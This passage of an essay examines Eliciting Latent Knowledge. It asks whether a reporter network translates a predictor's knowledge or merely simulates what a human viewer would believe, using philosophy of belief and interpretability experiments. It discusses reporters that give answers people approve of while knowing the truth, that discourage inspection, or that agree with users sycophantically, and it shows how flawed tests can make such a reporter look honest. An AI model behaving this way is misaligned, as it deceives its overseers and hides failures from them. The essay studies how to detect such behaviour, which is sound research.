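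But an interpretation doesn't have to be perfect. Lederman and Mahowald point out that people make speech errors and invent memories, and we still credit them with beliefs. By that standard, 99% accuracy sounds very good, and an interpreter might dismiss the simulator's other 100 answers as slips, even though those are the answers the vault's owner cares about. The comparison with rival interpretations is a reason not to dismiss them, because the hypothesis about viewers is just as easy to use and makes no errors.

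### Reporters that agree on every input

In a vault so simple that a viewer could spot any tampering the predictor can detect, the two reporters would never disagree, although they would still compute their answers differently. On a purely behavioural version of interpretationism, they have the same beliefs. Lewis's account allows their beliefs to differ, since the physical facts about them differ. But most of his principles concern Karl's behaviour, evidence and training, so it isn't obvious that a difference in processing alone would change the interpretation.

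Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, argues that inner processing matters, at least to whether something is intelligent. He imagines programmers who list every conversation that someone could type in an hour and in which one side's replies all make sense. The list is finite because anyone can type only so many sentences in that time. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and types the next line. After each further reply, it narrows the list to the conversations that still match and picks again. The programmers might choose the replies Block's Aunt Bertha would give. The machine would respond sensibly to anything, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers did all the thinking.

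Nobody could build this machine in practice. Block roughly estimates that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words. An hour's conversation might contain 100 of them, which gives about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*.

Dennett responds by adding the condition that the system must produce its sensible replies without an exponential explosion of search. Block answers that this is already a condition on inner processing, the kind of condition he was arguing for. *Behaviorism and psychologism* defends the behavioural view differently, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner processes, shows its lack of intelligence.

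Block's machine is also awkward for Lederman and Mahowald's criteria. They deny that ELIZA, a simple early chatbot, had beliefs, because we can predict its mistakes better by treating it as a look-up table. But Block's machine makes no such mistakes during its hour of conversation, and no person could use a list of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations to predict anything. It is easier to explain the machine's answers by supposing that it believes roughly what Aunt Bertha believes. An interpretationist who judges explanations only by accuracy, range and ease of use therefore seems committed to saying that the machine has those beliefs.

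We could also imagine a list of the translator's answers to every question about every possible state of the predictor. A reporter that looked up its answers in this list wouldn't translate anything, but the owner would be just as safe with it as with the translator, as long as neither the predictor nor the questions changed.

Block also describes a robot that is much closer to the human simulator. Its computer contains a description of your psychology. If someone asks for your favourite philosopher, you think for a moment and say "Heraclitus". If someone asks the robot, its computer deduces that you would give that answer and makes the robot say it. Block suggests that the robot simulates your thoughts without thinking them. By the same reasoning, a simulator could work out that a viewer would say the diamond is safe without itself believing that the diamond is safe.

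Block only sketches this argument, and he warns that intuitions about such cases are easy to manipulate. He adds that some systems of this general kind would be intelligent, but that this one isn't because the causal relations among its states don't mirror those among ours. The simulator that Christiano and colleagues describe, however, runs the viewer's own inference, so if its states mirror the viewer's step by step, it might have the viewer's belief by Block's test.

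### Three interpretations of a simulator

When a simulator answers "Yes" in an undetectable theft, an interpreter could make sense of the answer in at least three ways.

| Interpretation | What the reporter believes | What it wants |
|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | The diamond is safe | To say where the diamond is |
| Misleading answer | The diamond is gone, but people would say it is safe | To give the answer people will approve |
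| Report of opinion | People would say the diamond is safe | To say what people would say |

Charity in its simple form counts against the honest mistake, the only interpretation on which the reporter has a false belief. It also counts against the misleading answer, if wanting approval more than accuracy is a fault. That leaves the report of opinion, on which the reporter is right and has no bad desires. But we could make anyone infallible by interpreting their answers like this. A human viewer's mistaken "Yes" would also be true if it meant only that the diamond looks safe to people, but hardly anyone would interpret it that way.

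On Lewis's version of charity, the choice depends on what counts as the reporter's evidence. The simulator uses only the actions and the footage. We would have thought the diamond was safe on that evidence, so we should credit the simulator with the same honest mistake. But in the original design, the reporter shares a network with the predictor. If we interpret the whole network, its evidence includes whatever allowed the predictor to work out the theft. It then ought to believe that the diamond is gone, and we need to explain why it says otherwise. One explanation is that the training labels rewarded it for giving the answers people would give.

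Lewis also connects meaning to a convention of truthfulness, in which speakers try to say only what is true and expect the same of each other. This is a problem for the report of opinion. The owner takes "Yes" to mean that the diamond is in the room. If the reporter means something else by it, they don't share the convention the owner is relying on.

Further behaviour could help to decide. Suppose two situations have the same actions and footage, but a thief has taken the diamond in only one of them. The simulator gives the same answer in both, so assuming that the simulator itself knows about the theft wouldn't help us predict its answers. But the whole network might behave differently in the two situations. If the owner asks it to fetch the diamond with a robot arm, and it sends the arm to the pedestal only when the diamond is there, it would be hard to argue that the network believes the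 diamond is safe when it has been stolen.

The owner could also tell the system that someone will open the vault before grading its answer. A system that knows about the theft and answers to win approval should now switch to "No", while one that only reports what a viewer of the footage would say should still answer "Yes". If the system discouraged people from opening the vault only when the diamond was gone, that would also suggest it knew about the theft, because a system that only reports opinions has no reason to do that.

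But perhaps no behaviour would separate an honest mistake from a report of opinion, in which case Dennett would say there is nothing left to find out. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains the related view that there can never be a uniquely correct way to determine what someone means and believes. Lewis accepted some indeterminacy where no interpretation fits perfectly and several are reasonable compromises. But if two very different interpretations both fitted perfectly, he would conclude that we had not yet found all the constraints.

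### Whose standards?

An interpreter who applies charity compares a system's beliefs with their own. Lewis imagines someone objecting that this is only our opinion, and replies by asking whether we should use an opinion we don't hold instead. But if a theft from the vault is undetectable, the translator's correct "No" looks like a mistake to an owner who has watched the footage. An owner applying charity would then interpret the simulator as a reliable witness and the translator as confused, or as talking about something else. An interpreter who knew about the theft would judge them the other way round.

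Some work on ELK has borrowed the idea of a radical interpreter for this reason. An interpreter who knew all the physical facts could compare a reporter's answers directly with the room. But to define such an interpreter exactly, we would have to say what form reality takes independently of any description, and the resulting theory of meaning would depend on that answer being right.

One proposal instead uses an interpreter with ordinary human beliefs and provides better evidence. Let P_H be the probabilities people would reach by reasoning perfectly from their own model of the world. Let X be a possible answer, f the actions and footage, and t a complete record of the predictor's computation, including its inputs. The human simulator reports

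P_H(X | f),

while the proposed reporter would give

P_H(X | t).

In other words, it would say what people would conclude from studying the predictor itself, and not just from watching its video.

The argument for this reporter is that no other could be better by people's own standards. If people had good reasons to trust another reporter's answer, perfect reasoning about t would already take those reasons into account. The weakness is that the proposal requires people to look at the predictor and work out what it knows, which they didn't know how to do in the first place.

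### Beliefs in language models

Lederman and Mahowald apply interpretationism to language models. They begin with a rival view they call *bibliotechnism*, which holds that a language model is a cultural technology, like a library or a printing press, and has no beliefs, desires or intentions. Its words have meaning only because people's words do, just as a photocopied sentence about Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare only because the original does. They think this view can explain most of what models write, including many sentences that nobody has written before, but new names are harder for it to explain.

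In their example, they asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, to choose a historical person, make up an unrelated name, and use that name to state true facts about the person. It described "Marion Starlight", who belonged to the committee that oversaw the Reign of Terror in revolutionary France and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, although if ChatGPT made it up as asked, no text in the training data used it for him.

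On a standard theory, someone who introduces a name must intend it to refer to someone or something. Lederman and Mahowald consider whether the intention could belong to the people who rated the model's answers, its creators, the person who wrote the prompt, or the reader, and they find problems with each suggestion. For example, if a random process happened to generate the same prompt, the reply would still seem to refer to Robespierre, even though nobody had intended anything by the prompt. The puzzle disappears if the model has intentions of its own. Interpretationism makes that easier to accept, because it doesn't require consciousness or any particular inner state.

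Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, also draw on Dennett. They ask when people could reasonably attribute understanding to a model because doing so helps predict its behaviour, and they leave aside whether the understanding is "real".

We can't tell from either argument whether a model translates or simulates. People can invent a name and keep using it for the same person, so a good simulator of people would do this too. A model that does this might intend to refer to Robespierre, or it might only be continuing the guessing game as a person would. Lederman and Mahowald say that a model whose answers to every question were radically inconsistent would have no beliefs, but a good simulator, as we saw, would pass a consistency test.

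### Logging a system's attitudes

Chalmers wants to use evidence from inside an AI system. He proposes a *thought logging* system that would take a full description of the AI's computation, perhaps with facts about its environment, and list the AI's *propositional attitudes* over time. These are attitudes toward propositions, such as beliefs and desires. In his sample log, a chess program has the goal of winning, judges with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then makes the move.

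A reliable log of this kind would show which interpretation of the simulator is right. If it recorded a judgment that the diamond was gone and a goal of giving the answer people would approve of, the "Yes" would be misleading. The log has to record attitudes as well as propositions because, as Chalmers stresses, believing that something dangerous has happened is very different from having it as a goal.

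Current methods are far from this. Researchers have edited a language model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome and advises visitors to fly there to see it. But the edited model doesn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", so the edit doesn't seem to have changed a robust belief. *Sparse autoencoders*, which break a model's activations into millions of features, are better at finding concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, than whole propositions. A model's written reasoning already consists of propositions, but it can misdescribe how the model reached its answer.

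Probes can detect some propositions, but researchers have to train them on examples they already know to be true or false. That is possible in Othello or a small artificial world, but much harder in the vault, where the owner has no labelled examples of undetectable thefts.

Chalmers hopes that theories of content will eventually make logging possible. With a complete theory and complete knowledge of a system's computation and environment, we should be able to work out its attitudes, but no such theory exists yet. He also finds it tricky to say whether a pure language model's attitudes are mainly about words or also about the world, although he thinks such models can represent at least the structure of the world outside language.

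### Interpreting before predicting

Interpreting a reporter seems to require the very predictions that the interpretation was meant to provide. An interpreter who takes into account everything a reporter would do must already know what it would say if a theft were undetectable. But the owner wanted the interpretation in order to predict that answer.

Lewis could reply that he is asking how the physical facts determine Karl's beliefs, not offering a method of finding anything out. His all-knowing interpreter only dramatises the question. This answers the objection to the theory, but the owner still has no way to predict the reporter's answer.

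We interpret our friends from a small part of their behaviour and use the result to predict the rest. In Lederman and Mahowald's example, someone buys a cup of coffee because they want coffee and believe this is the best way to get it. We can then predict that they may want coffee again tomorrow, but not after they have drunk a lot of it. But the two reporters' answers from training fit two simple patterns equally well, so the owner needs other evidence before using an interpretation to predict anything new.

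The reporter's mechanism could provide that evidence, but someone who understood the mechanism might no longer need to talk about beliefs. Chalmers accepts that an account of a system's algorithm will often predict its behaviour better than attitudes such as belief. He thinks attitudes remain useful because people can understand them, and because they give a system's reasons and capture generalisations that an algorithmic account may miss. An engineer who traced the simulator's computation could predict its answer to one fake screen. An owner who knows that the simulator says what a viewer would think can also predict its answers about hacked cameras, hired actors and convincing tricks not yet invented.

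## Can the internal structure of a reporter show that it is translating?

Structural theories of representation give an engineer who traces a reporter's computation some idea of what translation would look like inside a network. These theories hold that a system's internal states represent things when the relations among the states match the relations among the things and the system uses that match. A translator should then depend on the part of the predictor whose structure matches the vault, and the engineer could check this by altering that part and seeing whether the translator's answers change.

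### What makes something a map

Suppose a walker's map has dots for a hut, a lake and a summit. On paper the lake is 2 cm from the hut and 4 cm from the summit, and on the ground those distances are 1 km and 2 km. The paper distances are proportional to the real ones, so the walker can plan a route with a ruler. If the printer put the lake in the wrong place, the walker may get lost because the map doesn't match the ground.

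The matching relations can differ in kind. Williams, the philosopher who imagined Poland moving its capital, gives the example of *place cells* in a rat's brain. Each cell is most active when the rat is in a particular place, and cells for neighbouring places are strongly connected, so connection strength corresponds to nearness. According to several models of route planning, mammals can find a short route to a goal by running this network without moving.

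Structural matches between a system and the world are very easy to find, so structural theories of representation need a further condition. Nicholas Shea imagines neurons whose slightly different colours happen to mirror some relation among things around the person. Nothing in the brain responds to the colours, so they don't represent anything. In an example from Williams, activity in a frog's brain happens to mirror the distances between asteroids in a distant galaxy. The frog's brain may well respond to that activity, but the asteroids have nothing to do with whether the frog catches flies.

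Philosophers describe the further condition in different ways. Shea requires the system to *exploit* the match, so that the match helps explain the system's success. Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie appeal to how the system interprets its states, and Paweł Gładziejewski to how those states guide its actions. Robert Cummins distinguishes what a representation depicts, which depends on its structure, from its *target*, which is what the system is using it to depict at the time. A walker who navigates this valley with an accurate map of the next one is applying the map to the wrong target. A simulator's inner verdict might accurately depict a viewer's belief when its target is the diamond, but then something other than structure must make the diamond its target.

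### Matches that a language model uses

Williams argues that an internal map of cities could help even a model that handles only text, though it isn't obvious how, since such a model never visits a city. Williams sets two conditions for saying that the map does help.

*Causal sensitivity* requires the model's processing to respond to the relations among its states. Williams cites a 2024 experiment by Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick on language models that had to name the capital of Poland. The models seemed to get from "Poland" to "Warsaw" by adding a list of numbers to their activations. When the researchers added the same numbers while a model was processing "China", it moved towards "Beijing", and "Somalia" led to "Mogadishu". The edit had no effect in 37% of cases, but these models do seem to compute with the step from a country to its capital.

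*Success relevance* requires the match to help explain why the model does well. Researchers have found that language models' states for colour words partly mirror the similarities among the colours. But people's use of colour words may mirror them too. The model might succeed because its states match that usage, in which case the match with the colours would be a side effect.

Williams proposes an experiment to separate the two. Someone could adjust a model's activations to fit the real pairs of countries and capitals more closely, and separately adjust them to fit the pairs of names that most often occur together. The adjustment that helps more shows which match the model relies on. The test for helping depends on how the model was trained. For a model trained only to predict text, the better adjustment makes its predictions more probable, even where the text is false. If people then fine-tuned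 the model to give true answers, the better adjustment is the one that produces more of them.

The closest study to this experiment so far is by Chen and colleagues (2023). They pushed two models' activations towards or away from the values that a probe associated with a city's true location. Pushing them away made the models much worse at naming the city's country, while pushing them closer helped only slightly. Williams points out that both models had learned only to predict text, so the study should have scored them on that. The study also didn't test the rival match, with how often names occur together.

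In the SmartVault, a reporter's internal structure could match either the room or what a viewer would believe about it. The simulator also has a map of the vault, within the viewer's model of the world that it runs. If an engineer improved that map by adding facts about fake screens that viewers don't know, the simulator would become right about the diamond in the undetectable theft and start to disagree with the viewer. Whether this is an improvement in its performance depends on whether its task is to report on the diamond or to match the labels. The training data don't settle which task it has, so Williams's account gives no way to choose between the two matches, just as teleosemantics gave none when the labels were perfect.

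### Changing the diamond variable

The owner can avoid this question by testing what the answers depend on. The owner first changes the predictor's variables one at a time to find which ones the reporter reads, as shown by changes in its answer. The owner then identifies the variable for the diamond's location and switches its value, keeping the actions and the predicted footage unchanged.

Let D be the value of that variable, f the actions and footage, and H a viewer's inference from them. Then

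translator's answer = D,
simulator's answer = H(f).

Switching D while f stays the same should change the translator's answer but not the simulator's. We saw this in the undetectable theft, and it also works in the other cases.

| Case | Translator, before and after the edit | Simulator, before and after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No theft | Yes, then No | Yes, then Yes |
| 2. Open theft | No, then Yes | No, then No |
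| 3. Theft with tampering a human notices | No, then Yes | No, then No |
| 4. Theft with tampering no human could notice | No, then Yes | Yes, then Yes |

This is an advantage over training on labels, because the two reporters give the same answers in cases 1 to 3 until someone edits the predictor. The owner can therefore compare them without ever having seen an undetectable theft. Editing case 1 creates a situation similar to such a theft, since the predictor's variable now represents the diamond as gone while the footage would convince any viewer that it is still there.

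If the answer doesn't change, the reporter may be a simulator, or the owner may have edited the wrong variable. To help decide which, the owner can make the opposite edit, which in case 1 means leaving D alone and replacing the predicted footage with footage of an empty pedestal. The translator should still answer "Yes", and the simulator should switch to "No". A reporter that changes its answer after the edit to the footage but not after the edit to D is very probably not translating.

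### How the test can mislead

A simulator can pass if the owner mistakes another variable for D, the diamond variable. Suppose the predictor models the people who watch the footage, because their beliefs affect what they do and so what the camera shows later. It then has a variable, B, for whether a viewer believes the diamond is in the room. A reporter that reads B is a human simulator that uses the predictor's model of the viewers. In cases 1 to 3, B and D always have the same value, so someone looking for D could easily settle on B. Switching B would change the reporter's answer, just as switching D changes a translator's.

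To tell B from D, the owner needs cases where a viewer is wrong. The owner could stage a trick without telling the viewers, or a false alarm in which the diamond is safe but the footage shows an empty pedestal. Such cases would separate the diamond's actual state from an ordinary viewer's beliefs about it, but not from the beliefs of an imaginary viewer who knows every trick the owner can stage. The predictor might model such a viewer too.

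If the owner switches D early in the computation, the predictor may infer that a guard will find the vault empty and change B to match. A reporter that reads only B would then change its answer. The owner can prevent this by holding both B and the footage fixed, but must find B first.

A genuine translator can also fail. Christiano and colleagues describe a predictor with a variable for each point in space but none for the diamond. Removing the diamond from one point may leave parts of it at others. Removing it from every point leaves a world in which the diamond is nowhere. The predictor would never produce such a world, and the translator may have no answer for it. To make a believable edit, the owner would have to put the diamond somewhere else, such as in a robber's pack, and perhaps add the robber. A predictor that stores the diamond's location in several places causes a similar problem,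 because a translator that compares the copies might ignore a change to one.

The predictor's concepts may also be finer than ours. Suppose the vault holds jade and its owner lives in 1763, when people couldn't yet tell the minerals jadeite and nephrite apart. The predictor can, and it predicts that a plan will turn the owner's jadeite into nephrite. Asked whether the jade is still there, a good translator should answer "Yes" whichever mineral the predictor has in the vault. Switching the mineral would not change the answer, even though the translator isn't simulating anyone. But the owner would want to know about the change if jadeite were the mineral that mattered. One suggestion is for the reporter to try out ways people might later refine their concepts, and warn the owner whenever the answer depends on the refinement.

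### Newman and Putnam

The test assumes that some part of the predictor is the diamond variable. If only a match in structure makes it so, that assumption may have very little content.

The mathematician Max Newman objected in 1928 to Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world and not its other qualities. Suppose a building has a lobby, a corridor and a vault in a row. Pair any three things with the rooms, one to each, and count two of the things as related whenever their rooms adjoin. The things then have the same structure as the rooms, and the only requirement is that there be three of them. If knowing the structure of the world means knowing only that some such relation exists, Newman argued, we know little more than how many things there are.

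By the same reasoning, any three variables in the predictor form a map of the building. The causal sensitivity condition answers this objection fairly well, because nothing in the network responds to the relation we made up, just as nothing in the brain responds to the colours of neurons. But two different things can share a real structure. For example, a simple model of the solar system, without its labels, could be mistaken for a model of an atom.

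Hilary Putnam's *model-theoretic argument* raises a similar problem about words. Suppose there is an egg as well as the diamond. We could decide that "the diamond" refers to the egg, and change the meaning of "in the room" to compensate. The phrase would now be true of the egg when the diamond is in the room, true of the diamond when the egg is in the room, and true of anything else when that thing is in the room. "The diamond is in the room" would then be true in the same circumstances as before. If we adjust every other word in the same way, every sentence keeps its truth value. So the truth of our sentences can't be what makes "diamond" refer to diamonds.

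An obvious reply is that "diamond" refers to diamonds because diamonds have the right causal connection to our use of the word. Putnam thought this just adds more theory, because we can reinterpret the words "causal connection" too. Lewis and others answered that the connection itself has to hold, and that making sentences about it come out true isn't enough. Lewis also appealed to his preference for natural properties.

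The egg would not harm the vault's owner, because under the scrambled interpretation "Yes" is still true exactly when the diamond is in the room. An interpretation is dangerous only if it makes people's answers true in some situation where the diamond is gone.

### Cheap truth

Some work on ELK argues that training could easily produce interpretations of this dangerous kind. In logic, a *model* of a set of sentences is an interpretation that makes them all true. We can think of training as a search for a model of the labellers' answers, in which their words refer to parts of the predictor. The reporter's dictionary should pair "diamond" with the part that represents the diamond. But another dictionary might pair it with the part that represents eggs and still, by accident, make the same answers true.

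More training data would eliminate most such accidents, because few things in the physical world have exactly the same structure. A penalty on complicated dictionaries would eliminate others. However, a reporter could also predict what the labeller would say, then construct a dictionary that makes this answer true of the predictor. Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic has a model, and logicians know how to construct one. The model may not fit inside a finite network, but a model for a few yes-or-no answers about a video doesn't need much space. The reporter could even make a new dictionary for every question.

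The human simulator counts as a translator by this low standard. If we interpret "the diamond is in the room" as true of any state of the predictor whose footage would convince a viewer, then all the simulator's answers are true, including its "Yes" in the undetectable theft. Requiring a reporter's answers to be true of the predictor under *some* interpretation therefore does not distinguish a translator from a simulator. The answers have to be true under the intended interpretation, and logic does not determine which one that is.

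Editing the predictor does catch a reporter that works backwards. If the owner switches the diamond variable in case 1, the footage stays the same and a labeller would still say "Yes". The reporter makes a new dictionary and repeats "Yes", while a translator would switch to "No". But the owner can conclude this only if they know which part of the network is the diamond variable, so the owner needs a dictionary too.

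### Any algorithm in any network

*Causal abstraction* is a mathematical framework for defining when a network implements a simpler algorithm. It uses an *alignment map*, a function that redescribes the network's activations as new variables, some of which correspond to variables in the algorithm. The network implements the algorithm if editing a variable in one has the same effect as editing its counterpart in the other. In a common edit, the *interchange intervention*, researchers run the network on two inputs and copy a variable's value from the second run into the first. They then check whether the network's output matches the algorithm's output after the same edit.

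*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a network that sees two pairs of objects and judges whether they show the same relation. It should answer "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. An obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. Researchers couldn't find groups of neurons that corresponded to these steps, but they found the algorithm when they rotated the space of activations so that each new variable was a weighted mixture of neurons.

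Geiger and colleagues apply the familiar conditions of information, use and possible error. Causal abstraction helps with use, because editing a variable shows what the system does with it. Error is harder to establish. Suppose a network follows the obvious algorithm except on one pair of different objects, which it treats as the same. A slightly longer algorithm that includes this exception fits the network perfectly, and under that algorithm the network made no error. We can say the network misrepresents the pair only if we prefer the obvious algorithm despite its worse fit, perhaps because it is simpler or because the wider system tends to correct the exception.

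The choice of map turns out to be a bigger problem. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be as complicated as we like, every algorithm for a task matches every network that performs the task. They assume that:

- the possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are;
- every layer of the network keeps enough information to identify the input;
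- every layer has some state that would produce each possible output;
- the network has enough room to compute the algorithm's steps in order.

The map can then do the algorithm's computation itself. Because the activations identify the input, the map can calculate the correct value of the algorithm's variable. It can also turn an edited variable into activations that give the required answer, since some activations produce each possible output.

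This also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". They searched language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters for an algorithm that checks the order of the names. With a flexible map, interchange interventions gave the predicted result 100% of the time, even in untrained models with random weights.

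A sufficiently flexible map could therefore make a simulator look like a translator. The simulator answers correctly in cases 1 to 3, so it meets the theorem's requirement that the network perform the task in those cases. The map could detect the theft in the predictor's activations and push the simulator towards the matching answer.

### Restricting the map

The usual remedy is to allow only *linear* maps, such as rotations, which can mix activations but can't calculate much. When Sutter and colleagues used linear maps on their largest model, the match improved roughly as the model learned the task and came close to perfect only at the end of training, as we would expect if the maps were finding an algorithm in the model instead of supplying one. But the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, so they may also have done some of the computation.

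Networks may also store some information in a non-linear form, as small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do. Geiger and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had found a non-linear causal variable in a pre-trained large language model, but Sutter and colleagues think the evidence for non-linear storage is growing. If Sutter and colleagues are right, an owner who allows only linear maps might miss a diamond variable that the reporter uses.

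Another remedy is to test the map on new examples. Sutter and colleagues trained their flexible map on one set of names and tested it on another, and it did badly. The owner could fit a map to thefts with torn screens and test it on thefts with looped footage. A map that had merely memorised the first kind of theft would probably fail. Like any staged test, this one can't cover tricks that nobody knows about.

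*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that even linear maps can introduce a spurious connection. In its thought experiment, a neuron added to a language model registers whether the subject of a sentence is male or female, but has no effect on anything. A separate direction in the model's activations controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A linear map can combine the two into one variable. Copying this variable from a sentence about a woman into one about a man can then make the model continue "The man next to the counter" with "are". This makes gender appear to control the verb, though the model normally makes no such connection. The researchers also found these *parasite features* in real models, in tasks involving grammatical agreement and the addition of two-digit numbers.

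The same thing could happen in the vault. Let t register theft in the predictor, with a value of 3 if the diamond is gone and −3 if it isn't. Let v be the simulator's verdict, which is 1 for "Yes" and −1 for "No", so the reporter prints "Yes" when v is positive and "No" when it is negative. Suppose a linear map picks out the mixture

m = t − v.

In case 1 the diamond is safe, so t = −3, v = 1 and m = −4. In the undetectable theft t = 3, v = 1 and m = 2. Copying m from the theft into case 1 raises it by 6. An edit along the mixed direction does this by adding 3 to t and subtracting 3 from v. The verdict v falls from 1 to −2, and the simulator prints "No", as a translator would. But v never depends on t when the network runs normally, and in a real undetectable theft the simulator would print "Yes".

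If the owner had changed only t, from −3 to 3, the verdict would have stayed at 1 and the answer at "Yes". So an edit should change as little as possible, and the owner should check whether each part of it has an effect on its own. This is easy with two labelled numbers, but in a large network the theft and the verdict may each be spread over thousands of activations, and it is hard to say when two directions are independent. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that two models can agree under every matching intervention without our knowing where in the network each variable is.

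If we require the system to *use* a structure, we therefore have to mean that it uses the structure during its normal work. That rules out Newman's invented relations, dictionaries made to fit an answer, and connections that exist only during an edit. It also favours tracing how information about the theft gets from the predictor to the answer, instead of only checking that an edit has the right effect.

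People might also train the reporter to do this tracing. Interpretability specialists would explain what parts of a network represent, and the reporter would learn to give the same explanations, starting with small parts and working up to the questions the owner cares about. Such a reporter would at least have to examine the predictor's structure. But it would also learn any mistakes the specialists regularly make, so it might learn to simulate the specialists.

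Following the predictor through training could help the specialists avoid some of those mistakes. If they know that the next batch of training data will introduce diamonds, they can watch for a part of the network that begins to respond to diamonds and track it as the network grows. By the time the predictor is too complicated to interpret from scratch, they would already know where to look. This could still fail if the predictor later develops a second way of modelling the vault, which is also why the proposal to update a reporter in small steps failed.

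## What have experiments shown about which reporter training yields?

An experiment can tell the two reporters apart only where the facts differ from what a person would conclude, as in the undetectable theft (case 4). But the experimenters must know the facts to score the answers, so they arrange for someone else to be fooled or uninformed, such as a gullible judge, a weaker model, or a reader who sees only the text.

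What a result shows depends on what the researchers measured. If they scored only the answers, they know only how accurate the answers are. If they used their own tool to decode the truth from a network's activations, they know the activations contain that information, but not whether the reporter uses it. To show that it does, they have to change the information and see whether the answer changes, as in the intervention test.

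### Telling a model how good its judge is

Developers often know how their feedback goes wrong even when they can't correct it. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (August 2026) uses this knowledge by adding a description of the judge to every training prompt. After training, the developers describe a better judge than any in those prompts and hope the model's answers improve to match.

In one experiment, the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct checked one-digit sums. A user offered an answer, wrong about half the time, and the model had to say whether it was correct. The reward depended on a number s, between 0.5 and 1.5, which represented how easily the judge went along with the user.

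| | Model says "correct" | Model says "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| The user is right | 1 or s, whichever is larger | 0 |
| The user is wrong | s | 1 |

The prompt gave s as a percentage of its highest value, so the labels in training ran from 33% to 100%. The test used a label of 0%, for a judge who never goes along with a mistake. A model that doesn't see the label earns 1 on average for either reply to a wrong sum, so its reward doesn't favor the truthful one, much as with a reporter in the vault.

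Over nine runs, models trained without labels wrongly said "correct" in 47.9% of answers, and models trained with shuffled labels did so in 47.6%. With the right labels, the figure was 21.6%, and accuracy was 73.8% rather than 51.5%. These error rates seem to be shares of all answers, half of which concerned right sums, so the models without labels accepted nearly every wrong sum. The averages for models with the right labels combine six runs that learned to follow the label and three that kept agreeing with the user.

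A wrong sum that the judge would accept resembles case 4. But whenever s was below 1, as it was for labels from 33% to about 67%, training rewarded the truth more than agreement. The models had therefore already been rewarded for rejecting wrong sums, and the test extended a pattern they had seen. To do the same in the vault, the owner would need some training videos of undetectable thefts labeled "No". The experiment shows that a label can make answers more accurate, but it did not examine how the models produced those answers.

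The other experiment has no clear place in the four-case table, because it measured political balance rather than truth. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on 6,300 texts with progressive or conservative slants, each labelled with its slant. When the prompt described an unbiased judge, the model was even-handed on 64.8% of 1,350 pairs of questions, against 49.8% for a model trained without labels. The original model was even-handed on 82.0% before it was trained on any slanted texts, so the labels prevented a little under half of the drop. A Claude model wrote the training texts and another Claude model graded the results, which may have raised the scores.

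*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* also considers whether a model might treat the description of its judge as evidence about who is really judging, and ignore a description of a judge that couldn't exist. It argues that a model will probably take the description at face value to some extent. Even then, a reporter told that its judge can't be fooled might simulate a very careful person, who would still miss a trick that nobody knows about.

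### Asking one model about another's activations

An *activation oracle* is close to the reporter that Christiano and colleagues imagined. It is a copy of a language model, fine-tuned to take in activations from the original, or *target*, model and answer questions about them in English. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained one on about a million examples. Its tasks were to answer questions about instructions in the target's prompt, give yes-or-no classifications of texts, and predict nearby words. The correct answers all came from the text or from existing labels, as in cases 1 to 3.

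They then tested the oracles on information missing from the text. In one test, 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B had each learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method of interpreting activations. In another test, a model followed encoded instructions that it had learned not to reveal, and the oracle identified them 59% of the time, against 52%.

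Karvonen and colleagues also taught target models facts about 100 invented people, such as each person's favourite food. They gave the oracle activations from a prompt containing only a name. It answered about 14% of questions correctly for the open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5, while an untrained copy of an open model answered about 5% correctly. When asked directly, the open models themselves answered more than 80% correctly.

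So the oracles do report some things that a reader of the text couldn't know. Case 4 also requires the reporter to contradict a false answer that a person has good evidence for. Someone watching the undetectable theft has such evidence, whereas a reader who doesn't see the secret word just doesn't know it.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, came closer to that situation. They first checked whether two earlier methods needed activations. In a typical question, the target received the name of a country and the describing model had to give the country's currency. With Llama 3 as both target and describer, the better method averaged 64% over six kinds of question. Llama 3 also scored 64% when given only the text, without activations. With another model, Ministral, reading the text scored 68%, compared with 61% for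 the method.

The describer might even be recovering the text from the activations. Li and colleagues trained a separate model to reconstruct the text this way, then answered the questions from its reconstructions. This worked about as well as the better describer on most of the questions.

They next taught the target facts about invented people, in three versions. In the first, the facts fitted stereotypes suggested by the people's names. In the second, they shuffled the facts so that the names were misleading. In the third, they made up the facts as well as the people. On the second version, the describers were saying what someone would guess from the name, since their answers matched the original stereotypes better than the facts the target had learned. On the third, both describers scored zero on every question, although the target had learned the answers.

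A human simulator behaves this way in case 4, where the visible evidence is misleading. The result doesn't quite prove that the describers ignored better information, because the target's activations at a bare name may not have contained the facts. But the describers also supplied facts of their own. When Li and colleagues taught the invented facts to the describer but not to the target, the two methods still gave the "right" answers 12% to 50% of the time, depending on the method and the question, whereas a faithful report of what the target knew would have scored close to zero.

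### Keeping the oracle from guessing

In what researchers call *text inversion*, an oracle works out the nearby text and answers from that, much as the human simulator does with footage. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* attributes many of the oracles' apparent successes to text inversion. It also found that their answers were often too vague to be wrong, and that they confidently made things up when pressed for details.

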